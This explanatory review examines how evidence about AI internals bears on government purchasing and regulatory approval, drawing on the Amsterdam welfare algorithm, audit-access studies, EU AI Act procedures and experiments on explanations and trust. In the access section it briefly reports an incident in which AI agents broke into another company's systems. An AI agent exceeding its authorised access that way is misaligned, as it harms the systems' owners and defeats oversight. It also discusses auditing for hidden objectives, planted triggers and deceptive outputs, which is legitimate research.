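# Interpretability evidence in government procurement and regulatory approval of AI products

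## What is interpretability evidence, and where could it affect a purchase or an approval?

Interpretability evidence is evidence about how an AI system produces its outputs. It ranges from a plain description of the system's logic to an analysis of the numbers inside a neural network. Behavioural evidence comes from the outputs alone: test scores, trials, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Governments weigh evidence about AI products when they decide which ones companies may sell and when they buy them for their own use.

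Developers design the training procedure, but the network learns its own way of doing the task, and a product can work well without anyone knowing how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

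A city welfare office might have to choose between two models that flag benefit applications for a fraud check. Both perform equally well on past cases, but only one comes with an account of how it arrives at a score. Amsterdam faced a similar choice, though it built its model, Smart Check, instead of buying one. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by the European newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque alternatives. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, also from Lighthouse Reports, describes Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each input. It had 15 inputs, none of them explicitly gender or ethnic background, and any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

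The city could see how each input moved the score, but this did not settle whether the model was biased. In a trial run on recent applications, the first version was 30 percent more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. Staff reweighted the training data, which removed most of that gap. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city shelved it that November.

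All of those findings came from counting outcomes for each group. A readable formula shows that an input raises the score, but finding out whether that input also tracks nationality among this summer's applicants requires data about the applicants. The case can't show whether the readable design did better than an opaque one would have, because the city didn't run an opaque model alongside Smart Check. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a black-box fraud model that a major Dutch city once used, makes the related criticism that explainability research rarely considers the offices and institutions around a model.

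### Five things people call an explanation

Smart Check came with two kinds of explanation, and there are at least three more. They differ enough that a result about one is weak evidence about another.

The most common kind of interpretability evidence is documentation of design and data. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives Smart Check's purpose, its status and the impact assessments the city carried out. The EU's AI Act requires fuller documentation from providers of high-risk systems, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (amended text, quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026). A reader needs only the documents to use this evidence, but has to trust that they match the product.

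Some models are simple enough to read directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists decision trees, linear models and generalised additive models. Smart Check is a generalised additive model. To read such a model, a reader needs the fitted model itself. Faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, is hardly in question, because the explanation is the computation.

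When a model is too large to read, a separate method can be used to explain an output after the fact. This is called a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple linear model that ranks which inputs mattered to a given classification. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income. LIME works on any classifier and only needs to query it, but methods that use gradients need the model's weights.

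A language model can also write out its own reasoning. In the user study for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw a mathematics exam problem, then the AI's answer with an explanation. Anyone who can query the model can get such text, unless the vendor hides it. The text is hard to place in the scheme because it is presented as a description of the model's workings but is itself an output. A fluent explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

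Mechanistic evidence comes from a model's weights and its activations, the values that the network computes as it processes an input. Ideally, researchers also check this evidence by changing those values and observing the effect on the output. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that shows how it differs from post-hoc explanation. CLIP, an image model, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A post-hoc method can highlight the label as the part that mattered, but that doesn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability testing would not have foreseen the mistake, which seems fair, though a tester who thought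 to try a label would have found it.

Terminology varies even within this last kind. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses "mechanistic" for tracing behaviour to specific components and "representation interpretability" for reading broader patterns, such as tone or intent. Both require access to the model's activations. The guide calls the first precise but impractical and the second practical but imprecise.

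### Who gets to look

Which of these explanations a government can check depends on its access to the AI system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as permission to query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and logs. Checking documentation requires outside-the-box access, while checking mechanistic evidence requires white-box or extensive grey-box access.

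Definitions of black-box and grey-box access vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model's written chain of thought as grey-box material, whereas Charnock and colleagues allow that black-box evaluators sometimes see it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. An agency that asks for a "grey-box audit" in a tender should define the term.

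The same work on forensics identifies who typically has each level of access. The company that owns the model has white-box access, an enterprise that deploys someone else's model has the logs and prompts, and an outside regulator arriving after an incident has inputs and outputs. Deeper access requires the owner's cooperation, which can be limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

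However, an examiner does not always need more access. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits, varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. In one, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers trained for the study, and queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals. In another, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input, and access was decisive. In the last, the auditor tried to spot lies by four large language models and gained most from the first hidden layer that became visible.

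This finding is consistent with what happened in Amsterdam, where the question was about fairness, although a synthetic classifier with five inputs is very different from a system used in a welfare office. The finding also suggests that an agency should decide what it wants to find out before it negotiates over access to a model's weights.

### Approval and purchase

A regulator's approval decides whether anyone may sell a product. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must go through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. One route uses a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to do the checking. In the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, the body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can require more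 evidence or further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It may access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It then issues or refuses a certificate and gives its reasons.

On this route, the provider can volunteer mechanistic evidence, or the notified body can request it as further evidence. The body can examine the internals itself only after everything else has failed. There is little practice to judge by yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment.

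A public body buying an AI product can set terms by contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a voluntary template, require a system transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output, and documentation good enough for the agency or a third party to assess compliance. An optional clause requires the supplier, at the agency's first request, to help explain individual decisions to the people they affect. This duty extends to source code, data sets and the reasons for choosing a particular model and its parameters, but the clause does not list the trained weights or tools for examining them. The agency also has to negotiate for whatever the clause does list, and a small city may not be able to get a large vendor to agree.

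Regulators and buyers also use the same evidence to answer different questions. A regulator checks a product against fixed requirements, so it might well approve both of the fraud models with equal scores. The welfare office has to choose one, and along with price and delivery dates, an account of how a model works could decide the choice.

Interpretability evidence would matter most to a regulator where test scores cannot settle whether a requirement holds. The obvious example is an absence claim, meaning a claim that the system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective or a planted trigger. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes establishing such claims as a central challenge for regulation that is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

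### The assumed path from evidence to sale

Advocates of interpretability tend to think that evidence about a system's internals gives people good reason to trust it, and that this trust leads to its purchase or approval. Sharkey and colleagues write that understanding a system's mechanisms would help people trust it and so allow its use in safety-critical settings. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) takes a more commercial view, in which certification bodies, insurers and procurement offices all rely on interpretability evidence. ARI wants governments to consider tax credits or procurement preferences for models with "demonstrable interpretability understandings", though it concedes that comprehensive interpretability remains unlikely.

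Each step in that sequence is a separate empirical claim, and any of them could fail while the rest held.

Interpretability evidence first has to be correct. *Explanation Multiplicity* assumes that an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It argues that circuits, the sets of model components that researchers identify as carrying out a behaviour, do not yet meet that standard.

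People who receive the evidence must then trust the system more, but only when it deserves it. Researchers call trust calibrated if it is high when a system is right and low when it is wrong. An explanation that raises trust whether the system is right or wrong would help a vendor's sales and leave the public worse off, so a finding of "more trust" is not enough to recommend an explanation.

Trust must also change what agencies buy, and price, accuracy and habit influence that choice too. There is little evidence that interpretability research has changed decisions of any sort. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

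Approval is different because a notified body applies legal requirements, and trust is not one of them. Interpretability evidence could secure a certificate by filling a gap in the file, even if it changed no one's confidence in the product. But the file may not need expensive evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points out that regulations require transparency as an outcome without prescribing a method, so a provider may be able to comply by supplying a well-written manual.

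The effect of interpretability evidence on purchases and approvals is hard to judge, mainly because researchers have rarely studied it directly. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) included some form of human study. Existing experiments on trust and buying mostly concern descriptions of a system or post-hoc explanations, and their findings conflict. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that some studies found that counterfactual explanations affect trust while others did not, and that most measure trust by asking people how they feel rather than by watching what they do.

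Very few studies show people mechanistic evidence. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is one of the first. Its interface used a small language model's activations to predict a chatbot's personality traits, such as sycophancy and toxicity, from the instructions a user had written for it. Users trusted the chatbot more than a comparison group did, but the interface did not change how they revised their designs. The participants were members of the public recruited online to design an emotional-support chatbot, so their situation was quite different from that of an official deciding whether to sign a contract or issue a certificate.

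## Do explanations make people trust AI, and is that trust deserved?

On average, people trust an AI system a little more when it comes with an explanation. But in most of the experiments described here, ordinary explanations did not help people notice when the system was wrong, and in some they made people worse at noticing. Nearly all of this evidence concerns post-hoc explanations, readable models or text that language models write. Only one experiment showed people mechanistic evidence.

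Trust is also easy to confuse with reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. For example, an official can distrust a fraud score but still act on it because many cases are waiting.

### How much trust an explanation adds

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. Sixty measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. To explain the AI, 30 studies used methods such as LIME, 25 used readable models, and 20 used visual methods that trace which inputs mattered. Atf and Lewis concentrated on non-generative AI, so their result is weak evidence about chatbots.

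The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in the paper's text). The paper's abstract calls this relationship "moderate", but the body calls it weak, which is the usual label for a correlation of that size. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4 percent of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. Other factors, including who made the system, account for the rest. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation did little for the residents' trust, which came mostly from their belief that researchers, not a company, had built the tool, so a vendor selling to a government can't count on the same source of trust.

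Explaining 4 percent of the variance in trust sounds like a smaller effect than it is. If one of two equal-sized groups saw explanations and the other did not, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a gap in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

Results also varied between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78 percent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The variance they report implies that the true correlations mostly fall between about 0 and 0.4, so in some settings explanations are associated with almost no extra trust. A correlation also doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust, since someone who already likes a system may also rate it as easy to understand.

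Research on clinicians has the same problem. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This is the largest of the ten studies reviewed in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower it depending on their form. This tally gives a study of two physicians the same weight as the Taiwan survey. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and the review's search ended in March 2023.

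The two mixed studies are the most informative because they looked at how clinicians used explanations. In one, physicians and pharmacists making prescribing decisions in cancer care often skipped the explanation because it slowed them down or seemed redundant. Others misunderstood it or read it only to confirm what they already thought.

### Do people decide better?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) measured accuracy instead of trust. This University of Bamberg meta-analysis covers 33 experiments in which people classified cases with or without AI help. Most of the explanations were post-hoc.

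Across 4,589 participants, people given AI predictions with explanations outperformed people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations. But when Haag compared AI help with and without explanations, across 7,706 participants, the advantage from explanations was only 0.09 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person who received explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53 percent of the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from the AI's prediction. A vendor who compares staff using its AI product with explanations to staff working without AI would get something like the larger figure, and could easily credit the explanations for it.

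Even 0.09 may overstate the gain from explanations, because the gain was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Leaving out the high-risk experiments lowered the overall figure to 0.07, which narrowly missed significance. Haag also compared three types of explanation (rankings of inputs, similar examples and counterfactuals) and found no significant difference between them.

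An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), also found no significant gain from adding explanations (0.07). It estimated that the true effect in another study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

These syntheses cover different studies from Atf and Lewis's, so the effect sizes can't be compared exactly. But if explanations raise trust several times as much as they raise accuracy, some of that trust is probably undeserved.

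### When the system is wrong

An average over many cases can hide what happens in the few that the AI gets wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested those cases in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

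The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the mistake less than people who saw only the prediction, although seeing it might be expected to help. In the other experiment, participants wrote down their own price for each apartment before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the last experiment they told some participants that its layout was unusual. With this notice, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

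Participants in the first experiment reported slightly more confidence in a visible formula with two inputs than in a hidden one with eight, a difference of 0.25 points on a five-point scale. However, they did not follow the visible formula more closely.

The explanations in those experiments were true, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, wrote explanations designed to mislead. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants to build a model that predicted who was too risky to release on bail, and they made it use race and gender, which law students had told them it should ignore. They then asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw its real rules, 9.1 percent said yes, compared with 88 percent of those who saw an explanation that omitted race and gender and mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

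The misleading explanation gave the same answer as the model in 98.2 percent of test cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement fidelity, which is not the same as faithfulness. Suppose a model labels a defendant risky whenever a forbidden feature, x₂, is at least 0. If a permitted feature, x₁, always has the same value as x₂, the rule "risky whenever x₁ is at least 0" has perfect fidelity but names the wrong feature. Real features rarely match that closely, but a zip code can partly stand in for race. A vendor could therefore report very high fidelity for an explanation that hides the forbidden feature a regulator is looking for.

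Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9 and 88 is too large for small groups to explain. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Letting people ask questions seemed to help. Six more students could explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

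### Explanations in ordinary language

Both of those experiments predate chatbots. More recent ones test prose explanations, which are easier to read than a formula and may be more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI assistant, some right and some wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations of AI advice in a similar way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Each cell of the table gives the figure for people who got only the AI's answer, then the figure for people who also got the addition.

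| Experiment | Addition | Followed correct advice | Overcame wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Written explanation | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 21.8% → 31.8% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Explanation by a language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

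Every addition made people follow correct advice more often. The last column shows whether trust is calibrated, and the results there differ. The small drop in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was not statistically significant, so explanations there neither helped nor clearly hurt when the advice was wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people evidently couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one, since they rated the quality of the AI's justification at 5.52 out of 7 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

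None of this means that written explanations lower accuracy overall. If the effects that Kim and colleagues measured carried over to a product that was right 95 percent of the time, its users' accuracy would rise by about ten percentage points, while they would catch about a fifth fewer of its errors. An agency that looked only at the average would be pleased. In a welfare office, however, those errors include the people whom the system wrongly flags for investigation, and for them the official's doubt was the safeguard. (Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the real numbers would differ.)

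More persuasive explanations don't necessarily win more agreement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation, but the increase tapered off as the explanations became more persuasive. Participants may have noticed that the explanations were trying to persuade them.

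In the experiment with mechanistic evidence, Karny and colleagues showed about half of the 80 participants a chart of their chatbot's predicted personality. After chatting with the bot, these participants rated their trust in it at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for people without the chart. This result is fragile because it was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance (p = 0.042), and the change in trust since the start of the session did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unwanted behaviour.

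We don't know whether the chatbots deserved that extra trust, because Karny and colleagues compared people with and without the chart rather than people with good and bad chatbots. When the researchers tested the chart's scores on prompts written to produce a set level of each trait, the scores tracked empathy and toxicity well but tracked hallucination, the tendency to make things up, only weakly. The chart was a useful warning for one participant, who had asked for an honest chatbot, noticed that the chart gave honesty little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

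### Explanations that help people catch errors

Defenders of explanations can fairly say that many of these experiments tested poor explanations. Their best evidence is the LSAT result, where explanations improved both columns of the table. Even then, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the reasoning step by step. That isn't true of a fraud score or a question about the population of Brazil.

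Other successful designs also gave people something to check or a reason to doubt. Links to sources did this in Kim and colleagues' study. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot added citations to its claims about a data set so that readers could open the analysis steps behind each one. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate, as calibrated trust requires.

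*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared explanations that gave reasons only for the AI's answer with explanations that gave reasons for and against it. When the AI was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanations. People preferred the one-sided explanations, and the odds that they called them helpful were 2.8 times as high. A procurement office that chose by staff preference would therefore have picked the explanations that led people to accept more wrong answers.

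An explanation can also help without raising trust. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, adding markings on the image to the AI's advice helped physicians without specialist training in radiology diagnose X-rays more accurately, but did not help radiologists. The markings made no meaningful difference to the non-specialists' confidence.

These benefits are easy to lose. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened a source only about a quarter of the time. When a wrong answer came with both sources and a written explanation, as it often does in commercial chatbots, only 23.1 percent of people still answered correctly, barely more than when it came with neither. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted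 itself, but they would lose that clue if the model wrote more coherently.

### What a public body can infer

When an explanation raises officials' confidence in a product, they will probably accept the product's outputs more often, though the apartment experiments cast some doubt even on that. Their confidence doesn't show that the outputs are right. To find out whether it is deserved, the agency could have some staff review past cases with the explanation and others without it, using cases with known outcomes and including plenty that the product got wrong. It should then count correct and incorrect outputs separately, as the table does. If the vendor chose the explanation, the agency should also put its own questions to the model, as the six law students did.

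None of the participants in these experiments were deciding whether to buy or approve a product. They were mostly members of the public, students and clinicians, and they usually judged one case at a time. A technical examiner with weeks to study a system might do better. The apartment experiments give a small hint of this, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the readable formula that it overvalued bathrooms, and they used that knowledge to design apartments that exposed the flaw.

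## How much does the public value explainable AI when it costs something?

People prefer an explainable AI system to an otherwise identical one, but they will usually give up the explanation for a large gain in accuracy or to have a human make the decision. This evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical systems. In most of them, the explanation was a set of reasons for a decision, or just a promise of an explanation.

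Asking people directly whether they want explanations reveals little, because they can say yes without giving anything up. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 Americans how important it was that AI be explainable in 20 different uses. The median answer varied by use, and was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole cases but 2 for organising pictures. In a later study, 261 people rated the importance of explainability for models that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every accuracy level. Neither result shows how much accuracy anyone would give up for explainability. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, add that people tend to give socially desirable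 answers when asked what matters to them.

A conjoint experiment measures how much people value explanations by making them choose between products. Each person sees imaginary products side by side, picks one, and repeats the exercise with new products. The researchers set every feature at random, so the products that come with an explanation are, on average, no more accurate or cheaper than those without one. If people still pick the products with explanations more often, the explanation must be the reason.

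### Choosing who screens a job application

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied on six features. In one pair, system A decided alone, wrongly rejected about 10 percent of qualified applicants and gave no explanation, while system B made suggestions to a human who decided, wrongly rejected about 30 percent and gave a "meaningful explanation". The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a system.

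| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human decides with AI help, instead of the AI alone | +27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection again | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation instead of none | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

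An explanation had less than half the effect of either of the top two changes. In the pair above, the human decision-maker and the lower error rate roughly cancel out on these averages, and the explanation makes system B the likelier choice. An explanation also moved choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points. This compares average effects, and Wang and colleagues caution against treating such comparisons as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

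Applicants valued the explanation almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants or 30 percent. If they wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for the re-review, where there was more reason to expect an increase because a re-review can reverse a rejection. They suggest that applicants value fair procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect, but they can't rule out other reasons. For example, applicants may doubt that a re-review works when a system makes many errors. If respect is the main reason, applicants might not value a more faithful explanation any more than a polite one.

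### How much accuracy is at stake

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether the public puts accuracy or explanation first. Nussberger and colleagues gave people a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to the reverse, for scenarios such as allocating vaccines and making hiring decisions. People leaned towards accuracy in both a first study of 112 participants and a second of 1,344, whose sample was representative of the US population by age, race and gender.

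The lean was modest. Based on the reported statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral midpoint. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which may have made it sound more attractive.

When a decision had high stakes or involved a scarce resource, participants rated explainability as more important, but they also favoured accuracy more strongly when they had to trade one off against the other. These responses are consistent, because high stakes are a reason to want both. However, the shift towards accuracy was extremely small in the larger study, so it can't support a rule that accuracy should take priority whenever the stakes are high.

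Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) seemed to find the opposite in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They asked 1,027 Danish adults 12 times each to choose one of three hospital AI systems or none. A physician's responsibility for the final decision carried 46.8 percent of the total weight in these choices, explanation 27.3 percent, testing for discrimination 14.8 percent, and performance only 6.6 percent.

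This is probably because the worst system on offer performed as well as a physician. A feature's weight in a conjoint experiment depends on the gap between its best and worst versions. Ploug and colleagues left out AI that performed worse than physicians because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt it. They accept that including it would probably have given performance more weight.

A newer experiment supports this reading, although it didn't include explanations. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had 3,000 US adults choose between visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Matching the general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of those points.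 The other 13.4 points, from improving on that to outperform a specialist, were a smaller gain than the 18.4 points from having a clinician present.

So people seem to insist on competence first and to care less about further gains in accuracy after that. A product that has passed a regulator's performance tests is already past the point where accuracy counts most, so explanations should matter most in a choice between two such products, like the welfare office's two fraud models with equal scores.

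A weak explanation may not be worth much to the public. The Danish respondents chose between no explanation, one worse than a physician's, and one as good as a physician's. About 70 percent of the value they placed on a physician-level explanation came from the improvement between the second option and the third. The experiment didn't specify what the explanation would contain, so we don't know whether a post-hoc ranking of inputs would count as physician-level.

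How much people value explanations also depends on what is being decided. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports on citizens' juries that weighed the two in several settings. It concludes that citizens may value explainability less in health care than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume. Jurors who favoured explanations said that explanations help people improve their future prospects and help humans find and fix biases. Both reasons apply better to a refused loan or job application than to a scan, because patients can rarely change what a scan shows.

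### What people would pay

In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert ran a conjoint experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Respondents valued explainable assistants, but minor costs were enough to cancel out that value.

Japanese consumers appeared keener on transparency. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that 833 adults chose between assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use, and that transparency had the greatest effect on their choices. Yet Tomohiro Ioku, who led the research, calls cost "a strong factor" and transparency a secondary concern for many consumers. Both could be true if a minority felt strongly about transparency, because conjoint averages combine how many people prefer a feature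 with how strongly they prefer it. Participants may also have been more willing to give up performance because user satisfaction is a vaguer benefit than fewer wrong diagnoses.

Neither result transfers easily to government. Citizens don't see a separate price for the explanation that comes with a fraud-detection model, and nobody asked these respondents how much of its budget an agency should spend on explanations.

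### Reasons from a public authority

People who are refused a visa usually can't ask another government with a better algorithm to decide their application instead. Experiments on public decisions therefore tend to measure trust or perceived fairness rather than choices, and participants don't have to give up anything to get an explanation.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested two kinds of transparency in scenarios about a denied visa and suspected welfare fraud. Accessibility is whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explainability is whether the authority gives reasons for its decision. Explainability had the larger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

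Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Reasons again increased trust, but accessibility mattered too, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion, as in the welfare case. FORRT's replication catalogue lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The finding about reasons is more secure than the one about accessibility.

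Letting experts examine a model's weights is closer to making the model accessible than to giving reasons for its decisions. If Grimmelikhuijsen's original result is right, this access would do little by itself to increase public trust. The Chinese result gives more reason to think it would help.

The content of the reasons also matters. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants read only the outcome. Others also read one of three explanations: an empty statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", the general criteria, or the criteria applied to the person's case. Participants generally thought automated decisions were less fair than human ones. Case-specific reasons made both kinds of decision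 seem fairer, but they improved views of automated decisions more, sometimes effectively closing the gap.

Henning and Langenbach wrote those reasons themselves rather than taking them from an algorithm, and participants could not check whether they matched how the decision was made. An agency could probably get the same gain in perceived fairness from a well-written letter whose reasons had nothing to do with the actual decision process. The same problem arose in the bail experiment, where law students accepted misleading explanations.

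People seem to want explanations most after a bad outcome. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared kinds of post-hoc explanation in a conjoint experiment. Counterfactual explanations were unpopular unless they followed a negative outcome, such as a denied loan. That makes sense, because someone who got the loan doesn't need advice on how to get it. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police run on 717 people, and found that any explanation increased their trust in the system and made them more likely to follow its recommendation.

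### From a survey to a real system

The public could react differently to a system in use than respondents did in the hiring experiment. In the experiment, no feature had a drawback, whereas a real review takes time and may fail. Respondents also had to pick one of the two systems, even if they would have rejected both.

People may also use a system they disapprove of. Wang and colleagues' respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer that judged its system by applications alone would overestimate how acceptable people found it. A welfare office would learn even less from counting applicants, because they have nowhere else to apply.

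Surveys also describe every feature to respondents. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, notes that Bracic and colleagues assumed patients would know that AI was involved in their care and understand details such as its training data and governance. Real patients may know none of this, and may not read an explanation even if they get one.

Preferences may have changed since some of this research. The German, Danish and slider studies came out before chatbots were widely used, and Ploug and colleagues suspected that their respondents were partly reacting to "a new technology" in general. This is less of a concern for the 2026 hiring experiment, because three-quarters of its respondents said AI had evaluated them before.

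None of these experiments offered people a finding about a model's internals, such as a report that examiners had searched its activations for a hidden objective. In the hiring experiment, the closest feature was the independent bias audit, in which an expert also checks the whole system and the applicant gets nothing to read or invoke. It had the smallest effect of the six features. But a bias audit checks for unequal outcomes, and people might care more about a hidden objective.

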